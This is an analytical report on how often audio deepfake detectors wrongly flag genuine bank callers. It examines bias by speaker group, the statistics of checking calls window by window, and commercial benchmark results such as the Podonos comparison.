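Training data can change whether a detector makes more errors on women's or men's voices. In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) compared five detector designs trained on ASVspoof 2019 with five trained on CodecFake, and tested them all on a mixture of six datasets. Four of the designs were in both groups. Every design had a higher EER for women after training on ASVspoof 2019, and a higher EER for men after training on CodecFake. The pairing of Wav2Vec2 and AASIST, for example, had EERs of 25.7% for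 women and 18.3% for men after training on ASVspoof 2019, and 14.2% and 16.2% after training on CodecFake. About 81% of the clips in CodecFake are of female voices, and El Kheir and colleagues attribute the reversal to this imbalance.

These gaps in EER may not match the gaps in false alarms. Women can have a higher EER because the detector scores genuine women's voices as more synthetic or synthetic women's voices as more genuine. A small gap also doesn't mean that a detector is accurate. The design with the smallest gap after training on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 58% for both sexes, which is worse than guessing.

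Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection*, published what they call false positive rates for five detectors trained and tested on ASVspoof 5. AASIST's rates were 35.8% for men and 27.9% for women, while a detector using WavLM features had rates of 9.6% for men and 11.0% for women. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AASIST wrongly flags men more often than women, and the WavLM detector does the reverse.

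The WavLM figures are probably not false alarm rates. About 80% of the evaluation clips in women's voices are synthetic. The paper reports that the WavLM detector gave a "positive" result for 54.3% of one class (genuine or synthetic) and 11.0% of the other. The paper defines "positive" as "flagged as synthetic", but then the detector would have flagged about 46% of all the women's clips. The paper gives 19.5%, which is exactly what results if "positive" means "judged genuine". In that case, the detector would have missed 11.0% of the synthetic clips, and its false alarm rates would be about 46% for women and 49% for men. The same correction fits the three other detectors that use the same classifier.

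AASIST's figures fit the paper's definition better, but they are strange in another way, because they imply that the detector flagged 28% of women's genuine clips and only 17% of the synthetic ones. In a follow-up, *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) report an EER of about 25% for AASIST for women, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. They also report the same 7.8-point gap in false alarms, but with women flagged more often than men. Neither paper settles which sex AASIST flags more often.

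In the follow-up, the training set had the same mix of genuine and synthetic clips for men and women, so imbalance could not explain the gap. Reweighting the training data anyway widened the gap in AASIST's false alarm rates from 7.8 to 12.7 percentage points. The researchers also found that the detectors scored men's and women's voices on slightly different scales, and that a simple classifier could guess the speaker's gender from AASIST's internal features 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

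Setting a separate threshold for each gender worked best. It cut the gap from 7.8 to 3.6 points for AASIST and from 5.4 to 1.4 points for a detector built on Wav2Vec2, without changing either EER. This would be awkward on phone calls because a bank doesn't yet know who is calling. It would have to guess the caller's gender from the voice, and would be wrong for some people. A criminal with a voice generator could also choose a voice of the gender with the more lenient threshold.

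### Age and language

Yadav and colleagues concluded that most detectors flag teenagers and people in their sixties more often than other adults. Wav2Vec2-AASIST showed this pattern only for teenagers. At the higher threshold, it flagged 12.8% of clips from American teenage girls and 0.6% from women in their sixties, the lowest rate for any age group. The researchers left out people over 70 because Common Voice had too few recordings of them.

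Parliamentary speeches fill part of that gap. Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025), in *SCDF*, collected genuine speech from 50 members of the European Parliament and cloned their voices with four generators. Four of the five detectors tested had their highest EER for speakers aged 70 or over. One detector's EER was 16.7% for that group, compared with 9.2% for speakers under 40. The researchers interpret this as synthetic versions of older voices being harder to detect, which would mean more missed fakes rather than more false alarms. With only 50 speakers in five age bands, a few unusual voices could also have produced the pattern. Experienced politicians speaking into a microphone are also a poor proxy for frail 85-year-olds on the phone.

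None of these studies includes an age group younger than the teens. Children rarely call banks, but a detector on someone's phone may have to check the voice of a grandchild.

For the same parliamentary recordings, the detectors' scores for genuine speech did not differ significantly between Czech, English, French, German and Spanish, but their scores for synthetic speech did. Differences in EER between languages may therefore come largely from the fakes. El Kheir and colleagues' results also suggest this. Across 23 languages, the gap between the easiest language and the hardest, German, was 25 to 31 points for detectors trained on CodecFake. The researchers think Bulgarian, Estonian and Maltese were easy because the synthetic voices in those languages still carry obvious traces.

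Genuine speakers of some languages may still be wrongly flagged more often than others. The parliamentary test had only 250 genuine clips per language, from ten people, so it could have missed a moderate difference. ARCAS's measured false alarm rate for Polish is high.

People speaking a second language differ from people who simply have a particular accent. Many callers with South Asian accents have spoken English since childhood, and the accent labels in Common Voice don't distinguish them from those who learned it later. Staněk and colleagues' dataset doesn't record native status either, though they mention that they could add it. Someone searching for words in a foreign language pauses in odd places and may speak with flatter intonation. Whether a detector reacts to these patterns is a separate question from whether it reacts to an accent.

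### Callers who become upset

A customer who has just discovered a theft may begin a call calmly and end it shouting. In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026), who work for the vendor Reality Defender, tested how seven detectors respond when a speaker's emotion changes partway through a clip. They set each detector's threshold at the equal error rate (EER) point for speech with a steady emotion, then applied it to speech with a changing one.

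On IEMOCAP, a collection of recorded two-person conversations, changes of emotion raised the false alarm rates of the detectors AASIST and RawNet2 by 18.6 to 24.4 percentage points. AASIST's average score for genuine speech rose by 1.66 on the log-odds scale, which would turn a score of 0.10 into 0.37. The effect on both detectors was largest when the speaker became more agitated.

A bank can learn little from the size of the increase, because both detectors did worse than guessing on these recordings, with EERs of 58.9% and 62.4%. Two detectors built on XLS-R showed a decrease instead, giving changing genuine speech lower scores than steady speech.

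The study also includes a properly matched test, in which ten English speakers recorded the same sentences in five emotions. The clips in each pair differed only in the emotion of the second sentence. The average scores of AASIST and RawNet2 for genuine speech fell slightly when the emotion changed. A third detector, SLIM, gave the changing speech significantly higher scores, but the rise was only 0.23. Most of the effect disappeared when the speaker and the words stayed the same, although anger acted in a studio may be a weak imitation of real anger.

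### Illness that changes the voice

Several kinds of illness alter the properties of speech that some detectors measure. In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) built a detector from measurements that clinicians use to diagnose speech disorders. Two of the most influential were jitter, the small variation in length from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next, and shimmer, the matching variation in loudness. In their clips, genuine speakers had less of both than synthetic voices.

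People with voice disorders generally have more jitter, so a hoarse caller would be classified as synthetic on that measurement. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could misclassify people with speech disorders and people who naturally speak in a monotone, but they didn't test it on either group.

Detectors that rely on breathing may also wrongly flag people who breathe differently. *Every Breath You Don't Take* (Layton, de Andrade and colleagues, 2024) reports that a detector that used only breaths separated real from synthetic speech without error in 33.6 hours of news audio. News readers breathe in the usual places, but someone on a ventilator may not, and people who have had a laryngectomy, the surgical removal of the voice box, breathe through an opening in the neck. Noise suppression on a phone can also remove breaths from anyone's call.

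The most direct test on patients is *HCFD* (Akhtar, Girish and Singh, 2026), which used recordings of people with depression, Alzheimer's disease and dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the speech muscles. AASIST, trained on CodecFake, correctly classified 48.6% of the English clips for depression, 34.2% for Alzheimer's disease and 36.7% for dysarthria. Its accuracy on the Chinese clips was a few percentage points lower.

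Those poor results for patients don't show how many genuine patients the detector flagged, because accuracy combines false alarms with missed fakes and the table doesn't report them separately. The fakes are also unusual. Akhtar and colleagues made them by passing the patients' own recordings through neural codecs, without generating new words or imitating a voice. On a phone call, such speech would count as genuine.

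Still, the test suggests that training matters more than any hard limit. When both were trained on patients' recordings, AASIST reached 56.1% on English dysarthria and the researchers' own design reached 96.6%. A detector can apparently learn to separate the traces of a codec from those of an illness if its developers give it examples of both.

### People who speak through a device

Some callers use a synthetic voice because they have lost their own. A person with motor neurone disease may type on a tablet that speaks the words aloud, in either a stock voice or one built from recordings they made before they lost the ability to speak. Warren and colleagues mention recreating a lost voice as a benign use of cloning.

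A detector that flags a caller who speaks through a speech synthesizer is correct, because a machine did produce the voice. The mistake happens if an agent or a piece of software then treats the alarm as evidence of fraud. False alarm rates never include these callers. A vendor that tests its product on genuine speech leaves them out, and a bank that checks its alarms will count these alarms as correct.

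People who speak through speech devices are flagged more often as detectors get better at catching synthetic voices. A detector that catches 99% of synthetic voices will flag a customer who calls the bank once a month through such a device on nearly all twelve calls in a year. A customer who calls as often with a natural voice, at a false alarm rate of 1%, has about an 11% chance of being flagged at least once. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 1% but doesn't help the customer who uses the device.

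More training can't stop a detector from flagging genuine customers who speak through a speech device. The device may use the same speech generator as a criminal, and then nothing in the audio distinguishes the two callers. Telling them apart requires information from outside the audio, such as a note on the account that the customer uses a speech device.

A criminal who learned of such a note could call with any synthetic voice, and the bank might wrongly attribute the alarm to the customer's device, so it would still need some other proof of identity. Enrolling the device's voice for speaker verification would not help much, because a stock voice is available to everyone who uses the product and a match would identify only the software.

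A customer who types to speak can enter a code from a text message but may struggle with a check that expects a prompt spoken answer. Typing also leaves long silences, which an agent who has just seen an alarm may take as another sign of fraud.

After a laryngectomy, some people speak by holding a small buzzer called an electrolarynx to the neck and shaping its sound into words with the mouth and tongue. Because a machine makes the sound and a live person forms the words, it isn't obvious whether a developer should label this speech genuine or synthetic in training data. None of the studies described above reports results for these speakers.

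### Finding the affected customers

A bank seldom knows its callers' accents or illnesses, and it may not want to record them. It can still check whether its detector repeatedly flags the same genuine callers by counting how many customers with a proven false alarm are flagged again on their next call.

If false alarms struck at random, the share flagged again would equal the overall false alarm rate. In the example with a small group at 10% and everyone else at 1%, that would be 1.45%. But people in the group are over-represented among those already flagged, so the actual share is

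(0.05 × 0.10² + 0.95 × 0.01²) / 0.0145 = 4.1%

Of 14,486 customers with a false alarm, about 594 would get another on their next call, compared with 210 if false alarms occurred by chance. The bank could easily see this difference without any information about customers' backgrounds. If false alarms always fell on the same people, the share flagged again would approach 100%.

A high repeat rate could come from customers' voices or from their phone lines, since a customer usually calls from the same phone over the same network, and a poor line can raise anyone's score. Comparing a customer's mobile and landline calls would help to separate the two causes. The bank could then listen to the customers whom the detector flags on both, and ask some of them how they speak and what they speak through.

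## What changes when a call is checked while it is in progress?

Software that screens a live call has to judge the caller from a few seconds of speech, before any money is transferred. It usually repeats the check until the call ends, and each check is another chance to flag a genuine customer. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of four-second windows may wrongly flag between 0.1% and about 7% of calls, depending on whether its errors tend to affect the same callers.

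### Judging a caller before the call ends

A detector that scores finished recordings can compare each one with all the others. In *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026*, Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek (2026) rescaled every score against the whole test set of an Arabic deepfake contest. They acknowledge that scoring files one at a time would give different results. A live system can compare a call only with those it has already processed.

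A system that checks a call in progress also has to isolate the caller's voice. This is easy if the phone system keeps the two directions of the call apart. If it mixes them, software must first work out who is speaking when. *Dialogue to Detection* (2026) describes a system for insurance claims made by phone. The system assumes that the agent speaks first and labels the second speaker as the customer. If that assumption is wrong, it can look for the agents' scripted phrases. Confusing the two speakers would send the agent's voice to the detector, and a synthetic caller could pass.

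Many people say very little when they first answer a call. *FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026) examines calls placed by an AI agent, which has to work out whether a person, a voicemail system, a menu or another AI has answered. Only 62 of the 481 people in the sample opened with at least four words that the speech recogniser could time. On a public set of recordings, accuracy rose from 94.3% with a five-second deadline to 98.2% with fifteen seconds, and then stopped rising. On real calls with a 20-second deadline, the system still labelled 7 of 241 live people as machines.

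Limited computing power matters most on a phone. Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, built a detector that runs inside a web browser on one processor core. The full XLS-R model took about nine seconds to process five seconds of audio, so it would fall further behind during a call. Keeping only the first seven of its 24 layers cut the time to 3.4 seconds on a desktop computer and 4.2 seconds on an ordinary laptop, with 1 GB of memory. The shorter model was also more accurate, averaging an EER of 8.4% on six unfamiliar collections, against 16.9% for the full one. But it would still keep a laptop core busy for 84% of the time the caller was talking. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) proposes a target size of about five megabytes and a delay under 200 milliseconds on a phone, and reports that no published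 design meets both.

Faster hardware can't shorten the wait for a caller to speak. In *SENTRY*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) designed a detector for equipment inside the phone network, where the final classification takes 220 billionths of a second. They didn't measure the time to a first verdict, but they point out that it depends mostly on how much audio the system collects. If a caller talks half the time, four seconds of speech takes about eight seconds to arrive.

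### Shorter clips, more errors

In *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector could recognise a synthetic voice from little more than "Hi". They compared their design, S-MGAA, with nine others on clips of up to two seconds, using simulated codecs and packet loss. The table gives average EERs for four of the detectors.

| Detector | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
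|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MGAA (best version) | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| RawGAT-ST | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| AASIST | 5.9% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| RawNet2 | 21.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Going from half a second to two seconds cut these errors by a factor of four to thirteen. The absolute figures are probably too optimistic for a bank, because the training data included the same kinds of simulated damage as the test data.

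A detector given clips shorter than its input length can flag most genuine speech as synthetic. *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (Roy, 2026) repeated two-second windows to fill AASIST's fixed input length, and AASIST then flagged 82.5% of the genuine speech in recordings of real meetings.

Other studies sorted existing test clips by length. In *RawTFNet* (2025), the EER was above 10% for clips under two seconds and about 5% for clips of two to four seconds, which matched the training length. The EER rose slightly for clips of four to eight seconds. The best version in *Fake-Mamba* (2025) had an EER of 9.4% on clips under three seconds and did better on longer ones.

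Sorting clips by length can mislead, because short and long clips may come from different generators. In *MOZAIC* (2026), a test with video as well as audio, the six-second group contained no clips from a generator that defeated every model. Models seemed to do 5 to 8 percentage points better on one task with six-second clips than with three-second ones, but the average gain was 0.1 points once that generator's clips were removed from the three-second group.

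### From one window to a whole call

A ten-minute call in which the caller speaks for five minutes gives 75 windows of four seconds. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine windows, and the bank acts on any alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that a genuine call gets at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^75 = 7.2%

If the errors are fully shared, so that the detector flags either all of a caller's windows or none, the share of genuine callers flagged stays at 0.1%. For the bank with a million calls and 1,000 synthetic callers, the detector would flag 999 genuine callers, compared with about 72,200 if the errors were independent. If it caught 99% of synthetic callers, 50% of flagged calls would be synthetic with shared errors and 1.4% with independent errors.

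False alarms in successive windows of a call are neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated. A caller keeps the same voice, phone and room throughout, so whatever made one window look synthetic will often be there in the next. But the caller also coughs, pauses and raises their voice, and the connection loses packets, so conditions change from one window to the next. Suppose the detector flags 5% of windows from 2% of genuine callers and never flags the other genuine callers. The average false alarm rate is then 0.1% per window, but 2.0% of genuine calls have at least one alarm.

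Roy's results suggest that real errors cluster in this way. Roy ran two detectors over 40 one-minute excerpts of genuine meetings. One flagged 1.7% of the speech, about 41 seconds in total, with a 95% interval, calculated by resampling, of 0 to 4.3%. If the resampling drew whole excerpts, the lower limit of zero implies that all the false alarms came from about three excerpts or fewer, because otherwise nearly every resample would have included some. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* gives indirect evidence that results also cluster by speaker. Trimming silence lowered the EER on short clips by 0.9 points, and five training runs agreed closely, but the interval included zero once it accounted for differences between speakers.

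The false alarm rate per clip is therefore a poor guide to the rate per call. The ARCAS detector of Selvarajan and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.16% of genuine clips on ASVspoof 5. If that rate held for each of 75 windows in a call, between 0.16% and 11% of genuine calls would raise an alarm.

### Combining the windows

A bank can reduce false alarms by waiting for more than one flagged window before it flags a call. The table shows the share of genuine 75-window calls that each of four rules would flag, first with independent errors and then with the errors confined to 2% of callers. The last column shows the chance of catching a caller who uses a synthetic voice for only three windows (12 seconds), if the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each one.

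| Alarm rule | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, 2% of callers affected | 12 seconds of synthetic speech caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one window | 7.2% | 2.0% | 99% |
| Any two windows | 0.26% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Two windows in a row | 0.007% | 0.32% | 77% |
| Any three windows | 0.006% | 1.5% | 51% |

Requiring a third flagged window before raising an alarm cuts false alarms a thousandfold if errors in different windows are independent, but only by a quarter if they cluster. If the errors were fully shared across windows, every rule would flag 0.1% of genuine calls. All the rules miss some short fake calls.

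Kumar and colleagues measured a similar effect in a component that detects voicemail beeps. Requiring four flagged frames in a row instead of three cut its false alarm rate from 1.0–1.4% to 0.44%. So after wrongly flagging three frames in a row, the component also flagged the next one roughly 30% to 45% of the time, whereas a fourth error would have been rare if the errors were independent.

Averaging the scores has the same limit. If a genuine caller's score is the sum of a part that belongs to the caller and the line, with variance *C*, and a part that varies randomly between windows, with variance *W*, then the average over *n* windows has variance

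*C* + *W*/*n*

More windows shrink only the second term. Averaging also dilutes short fakes, since three synthetic windows are only 4% of 75. Banerjee and colleagues use a running average that gives recent windows more weight. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that weights each window by e^(*q* × score) and learns *q* in training. When *q* is zero, this is a plain average, and when *q* is large, the highest score dominates, much as in a rule that acts on any alarm. The system looks for scams in general, not for synthetic voices. It gives its first score after ten seconds and updates it every two seconds, but it was trained only on complete calls, so its early scores may be less reliable.

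Averaging across windows doesn't always improve accuracy. Farhadipour and colleagues found that averaging overlapping four-second windows worked better for unfamiliar dialects, but a single window from the middle worked better for distorted recordings, where averaging would mix clean and damaged stretches.

### Adding up evidence until there is enough

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the number of windows vary with the strength of the evidence. The detector converts each window's score to a log-likelihood ratio and adds it to a running total. It raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper boundary, clears the caller if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for another window.

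The boundaries follow from the error rates the bank wants for the whole test. When the total reaches ln *A*, the speech so far is at least *A* times as probable from a synthetic voice as from a genuine one. Across all the calls that end in an alarm, the detection rate *D* must then be at least *A* times the false alarm rate *F*, so *A* can be set to *D*/*F*. The same reasoning gives the lower boundary. *Sequential Defense Against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks* (2015) gives the standard formulas, which in this notation are

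upper boundary = ln(*D*/*F*)

lower boundary = ln((1 − *D*)/(1 − *F*))

A sequential test adds up the log-likelihood ratios from successive windows of speech until the total reaches an upper threshold, which triggers an alarm, or a lower one, which clears the caller. For a false alarm rate of 0.01% and a miss rate of 1%, the thresholds are ln(0.99/0.0001) ≈ 9.2 and ln(0.01/0.9999) ≈ −4.6. If each 4-second window of a synthetic voice has a likelihood ratio of 20, it adds 3.0 to the total, and the alarm is triggered after four windows, or 16 seconds of speech. If each window of a genuine caller has a ratio of 1/5, it subtracts 1.6, and the caller is cleared after three windows. If one caller in 1,000 is synthetic, 91% of the alarms would be correct.

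Wald's rule matched the accuracy of fixed-length decisions in about half the time in *CoupleFlow* (2026), a study that uses brain signals to work out which of two voices a listener is attending to.

Adding the logarithms is valid only if the windows are independent, or if each ratio takes account of the windows before it. Suppose a genuine caller's poor line gives every window a ratio of 1.2, which is very weak evidence. If the same fault causes every score, the windows after the first add no evidence. But the sum counts 51 such windows as separate evidence, reaches 9.3 and raises an alarm, as if the scores were about 11,000 times more probable with a synthetic voice than with a genuine one. Any genuine caller with a constant ratio above about 1.13 would cross the boundary within 75 windows. The false alarm rate could then be hundreds of times the promised 0.01%.

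A bank can account for dependence between windows by running the detector on its own calls without raising alarms, then setting the boundary from the highest total each call reaches. It would otherwise set the boundary as it would an ordinary threshold. Confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.01% still takes at least 30,000 genuine calls.

### One early check or continuous checking

The table compares three ways of screening the ten-minute call. All three have a false alarm rate of 0.1% per window and raise an alarm if any window is flagged. The computing times are scaled up from Pascu and colleagues' laptop result.

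| | One window, early | Two windows, early and at a transfer request | All 75 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech checked | 4 seconds | 8 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Time on one laptop core | 3 seconds | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |
| False alarms per call, fully shared errors | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| False alarms per call, 2% of callers affected | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| False alarms per call, independent errors | 0.1% | 0.2% | 7.2% |

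Computing is a smaller problem on a server. Selvarajan and colleagues give exact times for six commercial detectors, which take between 89 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds per file. At those speeds, processing 75 windows would take between 7 and 87 seconds.

One early check is enough for a caller whose voice is synthetic from the start, such as the bots that Pindrop has described mapping automated menus. But it misses a criminal who starts the call in their own voice and plays a cloned sentence when the agent asks for authorisation. Wald's test also misses this if it ends once a caller is cleared. Restarting the test when the caller requests a transfer fixes this, but adds another chance of a false alarm.

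Continuous checking covers the whole call but may still miss a short fake. Roy tested two detectors on 40 meeting excerpts, replacing about three seconds of each with a clone of the same speaker's voice. One detector missed the clone completely in 35 excerpts and the other in 31, although each had found about 95% of the synthetic speech in conversations built from ASVspoof 5 clips. Roy attributes the misses to an unfamiliar generator. For a bank, a second check when the caller requests a transfer provides much of the useful coverage and adds at most one false alarm per 1,000 genuine calls.

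If a bank checks calls continuously, longer calls will produce more false alarms. With independent errors, a genuine caller who speaks for 20 minutes has a 26% chance of triggering at least one. The bank can find out what kind of errors it has by plotting the share of genuine calls flagged against the minutes of speech. If the share keeps climbing, the errors are largely independent, and requiring several alarms will remove most of them. If it soon levels off, the detector is repeatedly and wrongly flagging the same callers, and checking more windows won't clear them.

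## How often do commercial detectors and live deployments raise false alarms?

On short, clean recordings, commercial detectors wrongly flag between 0.1% and 53.7% of genuine clips, and ten of the 18 products in the main public comparison flag more than 2%. For live calls, nobody seems to have published a false alarm rate for synthetic-voice detection. A few companies have published how many calls they flagged, which sets an upper limit on the rate because false alarms can't outnumber flags. The lowest limits are about 0.06% of calls for Reality Defender and 0.12% for Pindrop. Both are far below the false alarm rates of the same companies' products on test clips, and neither comes with a detection rate.

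### Claims of 99%

Many vendors advertise accuracy of around 99%. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* explains that buyers can't compare these figures because each vendor picks its own test clips, threshold and mix of voice generators.

In a typical claim from 2024, Pindrop's chief product officer gave a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate below 1%. Biometric Update's *Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy detecting synthetic voice fraud* also reports Pindrop's figures of 98.3% for its check for a live speaker, 88% for its voice biometrics and 99.2% for several factors combined. The article doesn't give the test clips, speakers or threshold behind any of these numbers. False alarm rates below 1% can also have very different results for a bank. If one caller in 1,000 is synthetic and the detection rate is 99%, about 10% of alarms are correct at a false alarm rate of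 0.9%, and about 91% are correct at 0.01%.

Some newer claims do come with a named test. Modulate's *Deepfake Detection* cites an average equal error rate (EER) of 1.1% across the 14 public datasets of Speech DF Arena and converts it into about 11 false alarms per 1,000 genuine calls. But the datasets contain clips, not calls, and the average uses a separate threshold for each dataset, which a bank can't do. Modulate argues that one threshold works for all 14 datasets because its detector ranks first on both average and pooled EER. The evidence for that would be a small gap between the two EERs, not the detector's rank. In the version of the ranking that Amphion Team published, Modulate's pooled EER was 1.6%, which would mean 16 false alarms per 1,000 genuine clips.

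Sennhauser, in *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency*, describes Aurigin AI's detector as accurate and cheap enough to run continuously on every call, and cites a false alarm rate of 1.5% per clip from the Podonos comparison. If a bank checked five minutes of a caller's speech in 75 four-second windows, with that false alarm rate for each window, and acted on any alarm, between 1.5% and 68% of genuine calls would be flagged. The low figure assumes that all the errors fall on the same callers, and the high figure assumes that errors are independent.

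Buyers can run their own tests, but the results rarely become public. Pindrop's *Testing Voice Biometric Security Against AI Deepfakes* (2024) describes a test that 3Qi Labs, a testing firm, ran for a large US bank. Supervised testers of different ages, sexes and language backgrounds called from various phones and networks, and 3Qi cloned each tester's voice from 60 seconds of speech. 3Qi also varied the amount of speech per call and examined narrow groups, such as Spanish-speaking women who spoke for less than six seconds. The design is good, and it measures how often real customers are rejected as well as how often clones are accepted. The article reports that clones fooled several authentication systems but gives no error rates.

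### The Podonos comparison

Podonos, which evaluates voice software, runs the only sizeable comparison of commercial detectors on the same clips at the vendors' default thresholds. Its release of 29 October 2026 covers 28 systems, including 18 commercial entries from 16 vendors. Each system labels 2,262 genuine and 2,262 synthetic English clips, and only Podonos has the correct labels. Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for the top-ranked vendor, Neural Defend, reproduce the full table. The table below shows eleven of the commercial products and one free model. Its last column applies their error rates to a base rate of 1 synthetic call in 1,000, treating each call as one clip.

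| Product | Accuracy | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips missed | Clips refused | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0 | 50% |
| deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 | 20% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0 | 12% |
| Hiya | 99.14% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 17% |
| Aurigin AI | 98.21% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0 | 4.0% |
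| Whispeak | 97.70% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0 | 3.3% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0 | 1.5% |
| DetectifAI | 94.47% | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0 | 1.1% |
| Corsound AI | 87.79% | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | 0 | 2.8% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (free) | 70.47% | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0 | 9.4% |

Only five of the 18 commercial entries flagged fewer than 1% of genuine clips. Pindrop's product flagged about 140 genuine clips, where a rate below 1% would allow at most 22. Chance can't explain that difference, but the test conditions might, because Pindrop designs its software for phone calls and the Podonos clips are studio and audiobook recordings in consumer file formats. Pindrop could also raise its threshold for a customer who wanted fewer false alarms, but the software would then miss more than 3.7% of synthetic clips.

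Because half of the test clips are synthetic, accuracy is a poor basis for a bank to rank the detectors. Corsound AI is much less accurate than Whispeak and misses nearly a quarter of the fakes, but its alarms would be right about twice as often because it flags a third as many genuine clips. The free NII model, with an accuracy of 70%, would give more reliable alarms than Pindrop's product but let most synthetic callers through.

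Aurigin AI's detector became more accurate between May and October, but a larger share of its alarms would be false at a bank. In the first release, in May, its accuracy was 96.75%, and it flagged 1.5% of genuine clips and missed 5.0% of synthetic ones. By October its accuracy had risen to 98.21% because it missed only 1.1% of synthetic clips, but it flagged 2.4% of genuine ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision fell from 6.0% to 4.0%. Podonos treats 95% accuracy as the bar for production use, and in June it described the four products above that bar, including Pindrop's, as production-grade. A detector could reach 95% on a balanced test and still have 98% of its alarms be false at a bank with that base rate.

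The top detectors also differ by only a few clips. Deetech.ai made 20 errors, and its published rates imply that ten were false alarms. The 95% interval for its false alarm rate is about 0.2% to 0.8%, so between 11% and 32% of its alarms would be correct. Selvarajan and colleagues find that only ARCAS has a statistically clear lead, and that each of the next five commercial products has results that overlap with those of the products ranked next to it.

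The October figures for Reality Defender and Hive are the same as in May, and Pindrop's are the same as in June, so the table may not describe what those companies sell now. Over the same five releases, the error rate of the leading system fell from 1.95% to 0.07%, and the number of systems above 95% accuracy rose from two to 13.

### Who runs the test, and on whose speech

Podonos originally ran commercial products itself through their online services. It no longer does this, and the scores for every commercial product added since, including ARCAS, are based on predictions that the vendor produced and submitted. Since October, each vendor may submit one model a month and sees its result before deciding whether to publish it. Vendors can therefore keep poor scores out of the table, so the listed products probably do better than the market as a whole.

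The clips are public, but their labels are secret. A vendor could in principle work out many of the labels by searching for matches in VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS, the three well-known free collections that supplied the genuine clips. Nothing suggests that any vendor has done so. Accidental overlap with training data is a more likely problem. Developers have used these collections for years as examples of human speech, and a detector trained on a speaker's voice is less likely to flag that speaker later.

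A detector can still raise many false alarms on familiar speakers. The AASIST model was trained on data from the ASVspoof 2019 contest, which took its genuine speech from VCTK, and it flagged 52.6% of the genuine Podonos clips as synthetic.

The clips may also have been available before the comparison was published. A separate leaderboard, DFBench, uses 4,524 unlabelled clips in the same six file formats. Its organisers released them in September 2025, eight months before the first Podonos table. The two sets may be the same, though the only evidence is that their size and formats match. Resemble AI's detector ranked first on DFBench and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine clips, while the best research model wrongly flagged 12.6%. All 20 systems listed were less accurate on genuine clips than on synthetic ones.

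These clips differ from a bank's calls most in the speech. Nearly all of them are of people reading prepared sentences aloud into good microphones, with no phone line, background television or conversation. A detector's false alarm rate could be many times higher on customers' phone calls than on these clips, but we can't tell from this comparison how much higher.

### Refused clips and slow answers

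Three products declined to judge some clips, and Podonos scored them only on the rest. Hiya refused 104 clips, Corsound AI 649 and Reality Defender 779, including every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds. Refusing hard clips could inflate a product's accuracy. To check this, Podonos took the products that had judged every clip and rescored them on only the clips that the others accepted. Their accuracy changed by −1.2 to +4.2 percentage points. Changes of that size are too small to make up for Reality Defender's low score, but they can exceed the gap between Hiya and most of its rivals.

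A refusal is less serious on a live call than it looks in a table, because the detector can wait for the caller to say more. A bank would also rather have no verdict on "hello" than a wrong one. Refusals matter if the caller gives only one-word answers to an automated menu, because the detector may never get a clip it will accept.

Speed is harder to compare because Podonos timed only three products itself. Including network delay, Hive took 0.9 seconds per clip, Resemble's older model 1.2 seconds and Reality Defender 5.7 seconds. The other vendors timed themselves on their own hardware and reported between 24 milliseconds and just over a second. Reality Defender's software needed on average 1.52 seconds for each second of audio, so it would take over seven and a half minutes to process five minutes of a caller's speech. Resemble AI's *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results* (2026) points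 out that this is too slow for a live call, and that a false alarm rate of 53.7% would overwhelm a call centre. Resemble AI is a competitor, but both points follow from the numbers. They apply to the service that Podonos tested, and Reality Defender's product for banks seems to behave very differently.

### Telephone versions without results

Podonos has also prepared two telephone versions of the same clips. The narrowband version passes each clip through one of five codecs used on landlines, older mobile networks and internet calls, and the wideband version uses four settings of AMR-WB and EVS. Some codecs damage the speech much more than others. A speech recogniser got 2% of words wrong after EVS at its higher bitrate and 11% after GSM.

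These tests matter most to a contact centre, but Podonos had published no results from them by the end of October. The tests are also small, with about 905 clips for each narrowband codec, of which roughly 450 should be genuine. A detector that flagged none of the genuine clips would show only that its false alarm rate on that codec was probably below about 0.7%. Each clip also goes through a single codec, without the lost packets or handset processing of a real call.

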